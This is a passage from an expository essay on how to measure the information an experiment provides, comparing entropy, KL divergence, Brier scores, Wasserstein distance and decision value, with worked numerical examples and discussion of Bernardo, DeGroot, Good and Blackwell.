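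### Hard to predict, but easy to predict given the state

Writing the gain as H(Y) − H(Y | X) gives some practical advice. She should look for an experiment whose result she can't predict now but could predict if she knew the state. This table applies the formula to five experiments she might run on her hypothesis, still at 70%:

| Experiment | Uncertainty about the result | Uncertainty if she knew the state | Expected information gain |
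| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toss of a fair coin | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Test whose result is a foregone conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her test, wrong one time in five | 0.958 | 0.722 | 0.236 |
| Alternative test, which misses half the true cases | 0.934 | 0.700 | 0.234 |
| Error-free test | 0.881 | 0 | 0.881 |

Rainforth and colleagues observe that nobody needs to run an experiment whose result they can already predict exactly. The coin's result, by contrast, is the least predictable of the five, but knowing the state would not help her predict it. The best test in the table has a more predictable result than two of the worse ones, so choosing the experiment with the most uncertain result would be a bad mistake here.

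Choosing the experiment with the most uncertain outcome works when the noise is the same for every option. The astronomer choosing between two dates has the same instrument error on both, so H(Y | X) is the same and only H(Y) matters. She should pick the date on which she is less sure where the star will appear. This is roughly the date on which the star's predicted position varies most across the orbits she still considers possible. Statisticians call this method maximum entropy sampling.

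The noise can also come from a human expert. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the formula to choose which questions to ask the expert when working out which variables in a system cause which others. The method subtracts the expert's expected unreliability on a question from the total uncertainty about the answer, so a question scores badly if the expert would more or less guess, even though the answer would be hard to predict.

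### Measurements with normal errors

When the prior and the errors are both normal, the formulas become simple enough to do by hand. The astronomer's best guess for a planet's mass was 10 Earth masses with a standard deviation of 2, and her instrument's error also had a standard deviation of 2. Precision, the reciprocal of variance, adds up across independent sources. Her prior has the same precision as one measurement, so after n measurements she has 1 + n times the precision she started with, and her variance has fallen from 4 to 4 / (1 + n). As before, the entropy drop depends only on the variances and not on the readings, so

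I(X; Y) = ½ log₂(1 + n)

One measurement is worth half a bit, three are worth 1 bit, and fifteen are worth 2.

The KL divergence gives the same total in a more interesting way. The formula for two normals, with the subscript 0 marking the prior and 1 the posterior, was

½ [ln(σ₀²/σ₁²) + σ₁²/σ₀² − 1 + (μ₁ − μ₀)²/σ₀²]

in nats. The first three terms measure how much her uncertainty has narrowed, and she knows them in advance. The last depends on how far her best guess will move, which she doesn't know, but DeGroot gives its expected size. The expected value of (μ₁ − μ₀)² is the prior variance minus the posterior variance, so here the last term in the brackets averages n / (1 + n). The variance ratio in the second term is 1 / (1 + n). These two add up to one and cancel the −1, leaving ½ ln(1 + n), which is the same answer in nats.

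With three measurements, the variance falls to a quarter and the standard deviation to half. The narrowing contributes ½ (ln 4 + ¼ − 1) = 0.318 nats, or 0.459 bits. The expected movement of her best guess contributes ½ × ¾ = 0.375 nats, or 0.541 bits, which is more than half of the one-bit total.

| Measurements | Standard deviation afterwards (Earth masses) | Bits from narrowing | Bits from expected movement | Total bits |
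| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.139 | 0.361 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.459 | 0.541 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 1.324 | 0.676 | 2 |
| 63 | 0.25 | 2.290 | 0.710 | 3 |

The contribution from movement is at most 0.721 bits, because even a perfect measurement would on average move her guess only as far as her initial uncertainty. The contribution from narrowing has no limit, so it makes up most of the total in large experiments.

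The astronomer's actual belief shift can differ widely from the average. With three measurements, it will be 0.459 + 0.541z² bits, where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. It will be at least 0.459 bits, with about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 1 bit and a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 2.5. DeGroot recommends looking at the whole distribution, partly so that an investigator who learns far more or less than she expected can judge how unusual her data are and whether her model is reasonable. He also calculates the expected shift for a given true value. Three measurements will shift the astronomer's belief by an average of 0.59 bits if the planet has 10 Earth masses, and 2.22 bits if it has 14.

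More data bring diminishing returns. Each extra bit requires 1 + n to grow fourfold, so she needs 12 more measurements to go from 1 bit to 2, and another 48 to reach 3. If the instrument's error has variance σ², the general formula is ½ log₂(1 + nσ₀²/σ²), so halving the error's standard deviation makes one measurement as informative as four were before. Banerjee starts from a classical result that other well-behaved models follow much the same pattern. In a large sample, each unknown quantity contributes about ½ log n to the mutual information, or half a bit every time the sample doubles. He divides the mutual information by ½ log n to estimate how many quantities she is effectively learning about from the data. For the planet's mass and fifteen measurements the answer is 1.02, very near the true count of one. For a regression with thousands of coefficients, the estimate may be far lower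 than the number of coefficients.

### How much is one bit?

Three measurements, worth exactly one bit in expectation, halve the astronomer's standard deviation. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), a study of what astronomers can learn from the light of gas clouds, also equates one bit with a factor of two. Buchner's (2022) rule of thumb in *An intuition for physicists* is instead that one bit of information gain corresponds to a normal distribution's standard deviation shrinking by a factor of three.

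Buchner's rule is for the KL divergence of one result that leaves the mean exactly where it was. If the standard deviation shrinks by a factor k, the formula for two normals then gives

log₂ k + (k⁻² − 1) / (2 ln 2)

bits. For k = 3 this is 0.94, close enough to one for a rule of thumb, and an exact bit needs k = 3.13. For k = 2 it is 0.459, which is the astronomer's contribution from narrowing. The emission-line study uses the entropy drop, for which halving the standard deviation is worth one bit wherever the mean ends up.

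When an investigator plans an experiment with normal errors, her expected information gain is one bit for each halving of her standard deviation, because the average includes the expected movement in her best guess. An experiment that will shrink her standard deviation by a factor of three has an expected gain of 1.58 bits. Buchner's rule applies when the result is in and her best guess has barely changed. If her standard deviation has halved and her best guess has moved by one prior standard deviation, the full formula gives a gain of 1.18 bits.

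The discrepancy disappears for flat distributions, where all values in a range are equally likely. If a result narrows the range to a quarter of its width, Buchner's formula gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits, and the entropy also drops by 2 bits.

An investigator studying two unknown quantities can gain one bit of information without becoming surer of either one. In an example from the emission-line study, the standard deviations of two quantities stay the same, but their correlation rises from zero to about 0.87, which lowers the entropy of the pair by one bit. If she checked only the error bar on each quantity, she would conclude that she had learned nothing.

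## Why use the logarithm and not another measure?

Every figure in bits so far depends on the choice to score the investigator's forecast by its surprisal. The best-known alternative is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability she gives her hypothesis and the truth, which counts as 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. As with surprisal, lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the hypothesis is true and 0.49 if it is false.

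Under both scores, someone who believes a claim is 70% likely gets the best expected score by honestly announcing 70%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The plain difference between probability and truth, without the squaring, is not proper, because the same person would do best on average by announcing 100%.

### Other scores, other measures

Any proper score produces both a measure of uncertainty and a measure of belief shift. Write L(P, x) for the score of forecast P when the true state is x. Her uncertainty is the score she expects from announcing what she believes. The value of a result is, as before, the improvement in her score that she expects by her new beliefs:

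U(P) = Σ P(x) L(P, x)

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) [L(P, x) − L(Q, x)]

If the score is surprisal, the uncertainty is entropy and the value of a move in belief is the KL divergence. If it is the Brier score, a probability p has an uncertainty of p(1 − p), and a move from p to q is worth (q − p)². A positive result on her test moves her from 70% to 90.3%, which is worth 0.041, and a negative one moves her to 36.8%, which is worth 0.110. The average, weighted by the probabilities of the two results (0.62 and 0.38), is 0.067.

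Her Brier uncertainty starts at 0.210 and averages 0.143 after the test, so it also falls by 0.067 on average. The expected shift and the expected fall in uncertainty are equal for every proper score because her average posterior equals her prior, which is also why they were equal for entropy.

So the match between expected belief shift and expected fall in uncertainty does not favor the logarithm. But only the logarithm gives mutual information, which is symmetric between state and outcome. Average squared change in probability lacks this symmetry, since it is 0.067 for the state when the investigator learns the result, but would be 0.076 for a positive result if she learned the state.

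The choice of score can change which experiment she should run. Suppose the alternative test, which never comes out positive when the hypothesis is false, is improved so that it misses 45% of true cases instead of 50%. It then scores higher than her usual test on the logarithmic score (0.267 bits to 0.236) but lower on the Brier score (0.056 to 0.067). The rankings differ because the improved test has a 38.5% chance of making her certain, and certainty counts for more on the logarithmic score than on the Brier score. A move from 98% to 99% counts for about sixteen times as many bits as a move from 50% to 51%, while the two moves count equally on the Brier score.

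### Bernardo's argument for the logarithm

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, observes that a scientist typically has no clear idea of the utility of her results. He treats her report as the decision. She announces a probability distribution over the possible states, and the utility of that report depends on which state turns out to be true.

A blog post with the same title, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, goes through the conditions he puts on that function. It must be strictly proper, so that announcing her actual belief is her only best choice. It must be smooth. And it must be local, which means that her reward depends only on the probability she gave to the true state, not on how she divided the rest. Any function that meets all three conditions has the form

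A log r(x) + B(x)

where r is the distribution she announces, A is a positive constant and B can be any function of the state. B has no effect on the choice of experiment, since its expected value is the same before the experiment as it will be, on average, afterwards. Her expected gain in utility is then A times the expected information gain, and A only sets the unit.

The proof relies mainly on locality. Suppose there are three theories, and let f(p) be her reward if a theory to which she gave probability p turns out to be true. If honesty is her best policy, then moving a tiny amount of probability from one theory to another, starting from her true beliefs, must make no difference to her expected reward. This requires p × f′(p) to be the same for all three theories, whatever their probabilities. Because she could change one probability and hold another fixed, with the third absorbing the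 difference, p × f′(p) must be a constant. The slope of f is therefore proportional to 1/p, which is true only of the logarithm.

Bernardo's theorem requires at least three possible states. With only two, the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, so every score is local, including Brier's. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how to score a hypothesis that is simply true or false.

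With three theories, the Brier score is no longer local, because it adds up the squared errors on all of them. If the first theory is true, a forecast of 50%, 30% and 20% scores 0.38, and a forecast of 50%, 50% and 0% scores 0.50. The surprisal is 1 bit for both. If the theories are unrelated rivals, it is hard to see why the split between the wrong ones should matter. But if the investigator is estimating a planet's mass and the truth is 10 Earth masses, it could matter a lot whether she put her remaining probability on 11 or on 1,000. The blog post concedes that locality is harder to motivate than propriety, and most of the case against the logarithm depends on rejecting locality.

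### Any decision defines a measure

DeGroot doesn't restrict the utility function. For any decision, let V(P) be the payoff the investigator expects from her best choice when her beliefs are P. V is always convex (its graph curves upwards or runs straight), because the chance to learn something before choosing can't lower her expected payoff. DeGroot adds that every suitably regular convex function is the V of some decision, so the investigator can choose such a function without specifying the decision.

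The value of a result can be read from a graph of V against her probability for the hypothesis, with a tangent drawn at her prior. At each probability, the curve shows the payoff she expects if she chooses afresh, and the tangent shows the payoff she expects if she keeps her old choice. The information in the result is the gap between the curve and the tangent at her posterior. For the Brier score, where payoff is minus the score, the curve is at −0.087 after a positive result and the tangent is at −0.129, which gives the gap of 0.041 calculated above.

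DeGroot works out three cases, and in the first, the logarithmic payoff gives the KL divergence. If the task is to estimate a number and the penalty is the squared error, uncertainty is the variance and the information in a result is (μ₁ − μ₀)², the squared change in the best guess. For the astronomer whose guess was 10 Earth masses, a reading of 16 moves it to 13 and is worth 9 squared Earth masses. A reading of 10 is worth nothing, although it narrows her uncertainty. If the task is to name the most probable state, as in the $100 bet, a result is worth something only if it changes the investigator's answer. Her usual test raises her chance of guessing right from 70% to 80%, but both versions of the alternative test are worthless because she would guess "true" whatever the result.

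Some statisticians had distinguished measures of information that depend only on beliefs from measures that also depend on utilities. DeGroot thinks this distinction is less sharp than it looks, because choosing a measure of uncertainty, including entropy in bits, amounts to choosing a decision problem.

### Which measures correspond to a decision?

The economists Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, approach the matter from the other end. Given some formula for the amount of information in a single piece of news, they ask whether it is the value of that news in any decision. If so, they call it valid. They assume a finite list of states, and prove that a formula is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

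- News that leaves a belief where it was contains no information.
- No news contains a negative amount.
- When someone sees two results in succession, the expected total doesn't depend on which comes first.

The entropy drop fails the second condition. Given the first condition, the third amounts to requiring that two results be worth the same on average whether the investigator sees them one at a time or together. This requirement applies only to averages because, if the totals had to match for every sequence of results, only a formula that always gives zero could meet all three conditions.

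Percentage points fail the third condition. One run of the investigator's test moves her belief by 25.2 points on average. If she runs it twice and opens both results together, the average is still 25.2, because two conflicting results leave her at 70%. If she opens them one at a time, the expected movements add up to 42.3 points. If she paid an informant by the point, he would want to hold back the second result for a while. Frankel and Kamenica prove that valid measures are the only payment schemes that never give an informant a reason to delay.

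They also prove that no metric is valid, so no metric can be the value of information to anyone. A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions and never longer than a route through a third point. The Euclidean distance between two sets of probabilities is a metric, so it corresponds to no decision, although its square does. The KL divergence is not a metric because it is asymmetric, but this is no reason to reject it as a measure of the value of information.

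Each valid measure of information has exactly one matching measure of uncertainty, which is the information the investigator would expect from an experiment that revealed the state. KL divergence matches entropy, and squared distance matches Brier uncertainty. If she combines KL divergence with variance, the average information from an experiment need not equal the average reduction in uncertainty.

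For a yes-or-no question, each measure corresponds to a different mix of decisions of the form "act if the probability is above some cutoff". For example, a doctor might treat at 20%, and a jury might convict only at 95%. If the cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total value of a result is proportional to the squared change in the probability. If they are concentrated near 0 and 1, with density 1/(r(1 − r)) at cutoff r, the total value is the KL divergence. Counting bits therefore suits an investigator who expects many uses of her result to require near-certainty. It also implies an infinite loss for being certain and wrong, since no decision with finite payoffs has entropy as its measure of uncertainty.

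### What does additivity single out?

Lindley thought additivity distinguished his measure from others. DeGroot objected that the chain rule for expected information holds for every measure in his own class. The proof requires only that the investigator use the same decision throughout and average over results with her own predictive probabilities. By the Brier score, for example, the first run of her test is worth 0.0674, the second adds 0.0393, and the pair is worth 0.1067.

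Jones and Meng (2019), in *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design*, point out that she can't generally value each experiment from her original prior and add the results, even if the data from the two experiments are independent. One run of her test is worth 0.236 bits, but two runs are worth 0.398 bits, less than twice as much. Ginebra's reason for not requiring this kind of additivity is that she would learn nothing more by repeating a perfect experiment.

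Along a single sequence of results, the drops in entropy at each step add up to the total drop, as they do for variance or any other quantity, because each step starts where the last one ended. This property therefore doesn't distinguish entropy from other measures.

The kind of additivity that favours the logarithm concerns splitting the question, not the evidence. Suppose three theories have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, which gives an uncertainty of 1.485 bits. An investigator could first ask whether the first theory is true, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Half the time she would then need to ask which of the other two is true, and at odds of 60 to 40 that adds 0.971 bits. The expected total is 1 + ½ × 0.971, which is again 1.485 bits. With Brier uncertainties, summed over the theories, the whole question gives 0.62 but the two stages give 0.74. Shannon proved in 1948 that only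 entropy has this property, if the measure must also be continuous and grow with the number of equally likely possibilities. The requirement is attractive for comparing unrelated questions in a common unit, but someone who has one quantity to estimate and knows how serious an error would be has little reason to impose it.

### Ginebra's minimum

Ginebra thinks that the amount of information in an experiment has too many aspects for one number to capture, so he sets only three minimum requirements for any reasonable measure. The measure must be a real number, so that it can rank any two experiments. It must be zero for an experiment whose outcome has nothing to do with the state. And it must agree with Blackwell's ranking, so an experiment must score at least as high as any noisier version of it. Blackwell showed that one experiment ranks at least as high as another exactly when it is at least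 as good for every decision, and Ginebra calls a measure that scores the worse experiment higher "silly".

He deliberately leaves out invariance to relabelling, which the KL divergence has and the squared movement of the mean lacks. Most criteria that engineers use to design experiments also lack it. He accepts that invariance can be an advantage, but not when the parameter has a definite physical meaning. If the astronomer cares about mass, she needn't worry that her measure would rank experiments differently if she used the logarithm of the planet's mass instead.

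Ginebra also disagrees with DeGroot's earlier work, which defined the information in an experiment as prior uncertainty minus expected posterior uncertainty. That definition covers many of the measures that meet Ginebra's requirements, but not all of them. The square root of mutual information meets the requirements because it ranks experiments in the same order as mutual information does. But if the investigator tosses a coin to decide whether to run her test, any expected reduction in uncertainty must fall by half, and the square root falls by only about 30%. Channel capacity, the most that anyone could expect to learn from a test, also meets the requirements without fitting DeGroot's definition. The prior that attains it can vary from one experiment to the next, so capacity doesn't track any one person's uncertainty.

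Ginebra's requirements rule out very little. The logarithmic score, the Brier score and a measure based on distance all satisfy them.

### The case for measuring distance

Learning which of two equally likely masses a planet has is worth 1 bit, whether the options are 10 and 11 Earth masses or 10 and 1,000. Some researchers regard this as a serious fault. The statistician Jonas Mikhaeil and the political scientist Donald Green want funders and journal editors to have a measure of how much a field has learned from a study. Their 2025 paper, *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study*, recommends the Wasserstein-2 distance.

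Picture the prior as a pile of sand along a number line, which she has to reshape into the posterior. Moving a grain costs the square of the distance it travels. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of the cheapest total cost, for one unit of sand:

W₂(P, Q)² = minimum of the average of (x − x′)²

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing a value x drawn from P with a value x′ drawn from Q. On a line the cheapest plan keeps the grains in order, so that each percentile of the prior moves to the same percentile of the posterior. For two normal distributions this gives

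W₂ = √[(μ₁ − μ₀)² + (σ₁ − σ₀)²]

The result has the same units as the unknown quantity. Learning whether the planet has 10 or 11 Earth masses is worth 0.71 Earth masses, while learning whether it has 10 or 1,000 is worth 700. For the astronomer with the normal prior, a reading of 10 is worth 0.59 Earth masses and a reading of 16 is worth 3.06.

The distance depends on the units, so people can't use it to compare studies of different subjects. Mikhaeil and Green suggest comparing studies within a field, or dividing the distance by the prior's standard deviation. The scaled distance is 1 if a study removes all uncertainty without changing the best guess.

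They compare measures on four imaginary studies, each with a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. In the first, an estimate of 6.67 with a standard error of 5.77 gives a posterior with mean 5 and standard deviation 5. The table adds a column for the ordinary KL divergence of posterior from prior, a measure they leave out.

| Posterior mean, standard deviation | Wasserstein-2 | Entropy drop (nats) | Symmetrised KL (nats) | KL of posterior from prior (nats) |
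| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5 | 7.1 | 0.69 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| 5, 2.5 | 9.0 | 1.39 | 9.16 | 1.04 |
| 3, 5 | 5.8 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| 0, 1 | 9.0 | 2.30 | 49 | 1.81 |

### Do the objections to the logarithm hold?

Mikhaeil and Green mainly object that Lindley's measure ignores changes in the mean. They are right about the entropy drop, which is 0.69 nats for both the first and third studies although the mean moved further in the first. The objection doesn't apply to the KL divergence, which is 0.44 nats for the first study and 0.36 for the third, and they acknowledge elsewhere that it responds to the mean. The objection also doesn't matter when someone is choosing between future experiments, because the two measures have the same average.

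The comparison with the KL divergence uses a symmetrised version, the sum of the divergences in both directions, which makes the logarithm look much more erratic than it is. In the fourth study, 47 of the 49 nats come from the divergence of the prior from the posterior, which becomes very large when the posterior is narrow. The symmetrised measure gives the fourth study more than five times the value of the second, compared with 1.7 times under the ordinary divergence.

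A real disagreement remains, since the Wasserstein distance values both studies at 9.0. It depends on the absolute change in the standard deviation, while the KL divergence depends on the proportional change. In another example from Mikhaeil and Green, one study narrows a standard deviation from 100 to 19, and the next narrows it from 19 to 3. They print distances of 9 and 4, but their formula gives 81 and 16. The KL divergences are 1.18 and 1.36 nats. The first study is therefore worth about five times as much as the second by Wasserstein distance, but slightly less by KL divergence. Distance seems the better guide if larger errors do more harm. But it makes the value of a first study depend heavily on how vague people claim to have been beforehand, and Mikhaeil and Green warn that such wide priors have to be authentic.

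Mikhaeil and Green also say that the KL divergence lacks the general decision-theoretic foundation they give the Wasserstein distance. This is hard to accept, because Bernardo and DeGroot derive the divergence as the exact value of a result to someone who must report her beliefs. Mikhaeil and Green's foundation is a theorem guaranteeing that if the distance is small enough, the expected loss from any given action hardly changes, for every continuous loss that grows no faster than the square of the error. The guarantee covers a wide range of decisions, which suits a research community with many uses for a finding. But it concerns how differently people would judge a fixed action, not how much they gain by choosing a better one. The Wasserstein distance is also a metric, so by Frankel and Kamenica's theorem it is not the value of information in any decision.

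The KL divergence often provides the same guarantee. Kerrigan, Naesseth and Rainforth (2025) prove a bound in *A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* that, for a normal prior with variance σ₀², limits the expected squared Wasserstein distance to at most 2σ₀² times the mutual information in nats. For each single result, the squared distance is likewise at most 2σ₀² times the KL divergence, so with such a prior a small KL divergence implies a small Wasserstein distance and everything that follows from it.

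Mikhaeil and Green admit that their measure isn't cumulative. If a field changes its mind and then changes it back, they count both changes, because nobody knew at the time which belief was right. The KL divergence also counts both changes along a single path, as the 0.663 bits from two conflicting results showed, but its averages add up across experiments, unlike those of the Wasserstein distance.

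The measure has a bigger problem when the unknown is a yes-or-no question. If "true" is 1 and "false" is 0, moving an amount of probability Δ from one to the other gives a distance of √Δ. The expected distance is then 0.498 for one run of the investigator's test and 0.407 for two. By this measure she would do better to discard the second result unread, so the measure violates Ginebra's third requirement. Mikhaeil and Green designed it for the sizes of effects, however, and for normal distributions the expected distance does grow with the sample size.

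### Distance as a way to choose experiments

Averaging the squared distance avoids this problem. Helin, Marzouk and Rojo-Garcia (2025) show in *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria* that the squared version meets all of Ginebra's requirements when the list of states is finite. They expect the result to extend to continuous quantities but don't prove it. On a yes-or-no question, the squared distance is the number of percentage points the probability moves, so two runs of the test score 0.252, the same as one. Ginebra's requirements allow this, but it is a drawback.

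The criterion makes more sense for measurements. In the normal case with a single unknown, their formula reduces to

expected W₂² = 2σ₀(σ₀ − σ₁)

For the astronomer, whose prior standard deviation is 2 Earth masses, a perfect instrument would be worth 8 squared Earth masses. Three measurements are worth 4, fifteen are worth 6 and sixty-three are worth 7. In bits, these three sets of measurements are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the value grows without limit as measurements are added.

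Helin and colleagues work on imaging, where the lack of a limit can cause trouble. Suppose two pixels each have a standard deviation of 10. One design would reduce the first pixel's to 0.01 and leave the second pixel unmeasured, while another would reduce both to 1. The first design gives about 10 bits and the second 6.6, so an investigator who maximised information would choose the first and learn nothing new about the second pixel. The expected squared distances are about 200 for the first design and 360 for the second, which favours measuring both pixels.

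Kerrigan and colleagues let the experimenter choose the penalty for moving probability from one value to another, so that it matches the errors she cares about. They object that mutual information can't express such a preference, because it has no units and stays the same under any relabelling. In one of their examples, a sensor has to locate a source on a line. Mutual information is highest with the sensor at the origin, where the source is most likely to be. But a sensor there can't distinguish a source on the left from one on the right, so the posterior has two separate peaks. Their criterion, mutual transport dependence, places the sensor about 1.3 units to one side, which gives a posterior with a single peak or a sharp concentration. The entropy of a two-peaked belief depends on how narrow the peaks are and not on how far apart they lie, so a logarithmic measure is unaffected by how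 far the wrong peak is from the source.

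## Is the most informative experiment also the most useful?

The most informative experiment is not always the most useful. An investigator who has to act on her result can value an experiment by its decision value, which is the payoff she expects if she can choose her action after seeing the outcome, minus the payoff she expects if she has to choose now. In the $100 bet on her hypothesis, she has a 70% chance of winning now and would have an 80% chance after her usual test, so the test is worth $10. Decision value can rank two experiments in the opposite order from their mutual information.

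### Free evidence never lowers the expected payoff

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that decision value can't be negative if the experiment is free. He was answering a puzzle about why anyone should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Write E[U(a) | y] for the payoff she expects from action a once she has seen outcome y. The best she can expect is then

choosing now: max_a Σ_y p(y) E[U(a) | y]

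choosing afterwards: Σ_y p(y) max_a E[U(a) | y]

She picks one action for all outcomes in the first line, and the best action for each outcome in the second. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes the first line as the maximum of an average and the second as the average of the maxima, and the first can never exceed the second. They are equal if the same action is best whatever the outcome. So an experiment that can't change her choice has no decision value, however much it changes her beliefs.

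Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, finds an earlier form of Good's theorem in L. J. Savage's 1954 book on statistics and a sketch of it in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Savage and Good assumed that people learn their evidence with certainty. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a label in poor light.

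Skyrms also states the proof's assumptions. The experiment must not spoil what it tests, as lighting your only match to check that it is dry would. The investigator must also be certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. And "free" must mean that getting the information has no downside of any kind. Schwarz imagines someone who would rather read a crime novel than a biography because of the suspense. A free plot summary would ruin the novel and leave her with the biography. The guarantee also holds only by the investigator's own probabilities, and can fail in practice if her model of the experiment is wrong.

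Stranger exceptions arise when the decision to look is evidence about the state. In Newcomb's problem, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that a man would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that he would also take a second box with $1,000 in plain view. Evidential decision theory judges an act partly by what it indicates, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Skyrms thinks a follower of this theory would refuse a free peek inside the opaque box, because he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque one is empty.

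Schwarz gives a similar example against causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes. A reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected a man to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she didn't. He can take one box, and he thinks each prediction was equally likely. If he doesn't look, he will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If he looks, he will become confident that the money is in the black box and take that, though by his present beliefs it is worth only 50 cents. Most laboratory tests don't involve anything like this.

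### Expecting to get closer to the truth

Even an investigator with no decision to make can expect an experiment to make her more confident in whichever answer is true, though she can't expect it to make her more confident in her hypothesis. This result is sometimes called the principle of predicted improvement. If she gives her hypothesis a 70% probability, her expected probability for the true answer is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Her usual test raises this to 71.5% on average.

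The improvement holds whichever state is true, as Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*. If her hypothesis is true, the test raises her probability for the truth from 70% to an average of 79.6%. If it is false, the test raises that probability from 30% to an average of 52.5%. Francetich and Kreps asked many colleagues in economics and statistics about this fact, and none knew it, though none found it surprising. Good published a logarithmic version in a 1965 article and credited Alan Turing.

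A single result can still mislead, and may even be likely to. In Francetich and Kreps's example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that her die is loaded so that a five comes up one time in five instead of one in six. If it is loaded, there is an 80% chance that her next throw will show some other number and lower her probability to 9.6%. A five would raise it to 11.8%, so her average probability after throwing a loaded die is 10.06%. Francetich and Kreps also give a formula that limits the risk of being led far astray. For an investigator who starts at 70%, it gives at most a 12% chance that she will assign a true hypothesis a probability below 5% when she stops testing, however many tests she runs.

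Good's theorem also applies to forecasts if the decision is what probability to announce. Under any strictly proper score, an investigator expects to score better by updating on relevant evidence than by ignoring it. Pruss (2024), in *a feature of logarithmic scoring rule*, calls this being strictly open-minded. Schurz (2024), in *The Principle of Total Evidence*, builds on Good's proof to argue on purely epistemic grounds that people should use all the evidence they have.

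### Experiments that everyone ranks the same way

Good's theorem compares an experiment with doing nothing. Comparing two experiments is harder, but one case is easy. Suppose a new test is right nine times in ten, while the investigator's usual test is right eight times in ten. If she reverses the new test's result at random one time in eight, it will be right with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, the same as the usual test. She can therefore do at least as well with the new test as with the usual one in any decision.

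The converse, which is the harder half of Blackwell's theorem, is that if no added noise can turn the first experiment into the second, then the second is worth more for some decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if it can do at least as well in every decision. Sherman and Stein proved that this definition agrees with Blackwell's own comparison when the number of outcomes is finite, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) gives a shorter proof.

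The ranking is the same for every prior, because changing the prior affects a decision in the same way as rescaling the payoffs in each state. If an experiment is better for all decisions under one prior that gives every state a positive probability, it is also better for all decisions under any other prior.

Whenever Blackwell's ranking can compare two experiments, mutual information agrees with it. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that the better experiment lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as the other by every concave measure of uncertainty, including entropy.

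But most pairs of experiments have no such ranking. For a yes-or-no question and tests with two outcomes, Pruss (2025) gives a simple check in *Comparing binary experiments for binary questions*. Each test leaves the investigator with one of two probabilities, and one test is at least as good as another exactly when the interval between its two probabilities contains the other's interval. Starting from 70%, her usual test leads to 36.8% or 90.3%, and the more accurate one to 20.6% or 95.5%, so the second interval contains the first. The alternative test that misses half the true cases leads to 53.8% or 100%. This interval and the usual test's interval don't contain each other, so which of the two tests is better depends on what she wants it for.

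Pruss (2025), in *Comparing binary experiments for non-binary questions*, extends the check to questions with more than two answers. A belief is then a point in a space with several dimensions, and the line segment between one test's two possible posteriors must contain the segment between the other's. Two segments rarely lie on the same line, so he concludes that a comparison usually needs a particular scoring rule. In a later post, *More on experiments* (2025), he adds that with more than one yes-or-no question, the ranking can depend on the prior. That claim seems mistaken, since the rescaling argument works for any number of states.

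### A drug that needs 90% confidence

When Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank two experiments, mutual information still gives a ranking, but it can place the less useful experiment higher. Suppose a regulator thinks a drug is 50% likely to work. Approving it yields a gain of 1 if it works and a loss of 9 if it doesn't, and rejecting it yields 0. She should approve only if her probability that it works is over 90%, because at exactly 90% the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.9.

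She can run one of two tests. Test A is right 80% of the time, whether or not the drug works. Test B reveals the truth one time in five and is otherwise inconclusive. Test A gives 0.278 bits of information on average but can't raise her confidence that the drug works above 80%, so she would reject the drug whatever the result. Test B gives only 0.2 bits, but it has a 10% chance of proving that the drug works, in which case she approves it and gains 1.

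If she only has to guess whether the drug works, and wins a prize of 1 if she is right, the order reverses. Test A raises her chance of being right from 50% to 80%. Test B raises it only to 60%, because four times out of five she still has to guess blindly.

| | Test A | Test B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected information gain | 0.278 bits | 0.200 bits |
| Value for the approval decision | 0 | 0.1 |
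| Value for the guessing task | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The error rates show why neither test's results can be simulated from the other's. If the regulator insists on never approving a useless drug, test B lets her approve 20% of the drugs that work, while test A lets her approve none of them. If she is willing to approve 20% of the useless drugs, test A lets her approve 80% of the working ones, while test B lets her approve only 40%.

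Pruss's method of comparing intervals doesn't work here because test B has three outcomes, and he warns that the method fails for such experiments. Test B can move her probability to 0% or 100%, an interval that contains test A's 20% to 80%, yet it is worse for guessing. Pruss compares tossing a coin to find out whether it is double-headed with tossing it only if a second coin comes up heads. The possible posteriors cover the same interval, but the second procedure is worse because half the time it gives no information.

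Everyday decisions have cutoffs too. In one of Pruss's examples, a swimmer will set out for the pool if his goggles are at least 50% likely to be watertight, so a test that leaves him 55% confident is as good as one that leaves him 95% confident. An astronaut with an optional task outside the spacecraft won't go out in a suit that is only 95% likely to be sound, so a test that can't raise her confidence above 95% is useless to her.

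### Evidence that is worthless in small amounts

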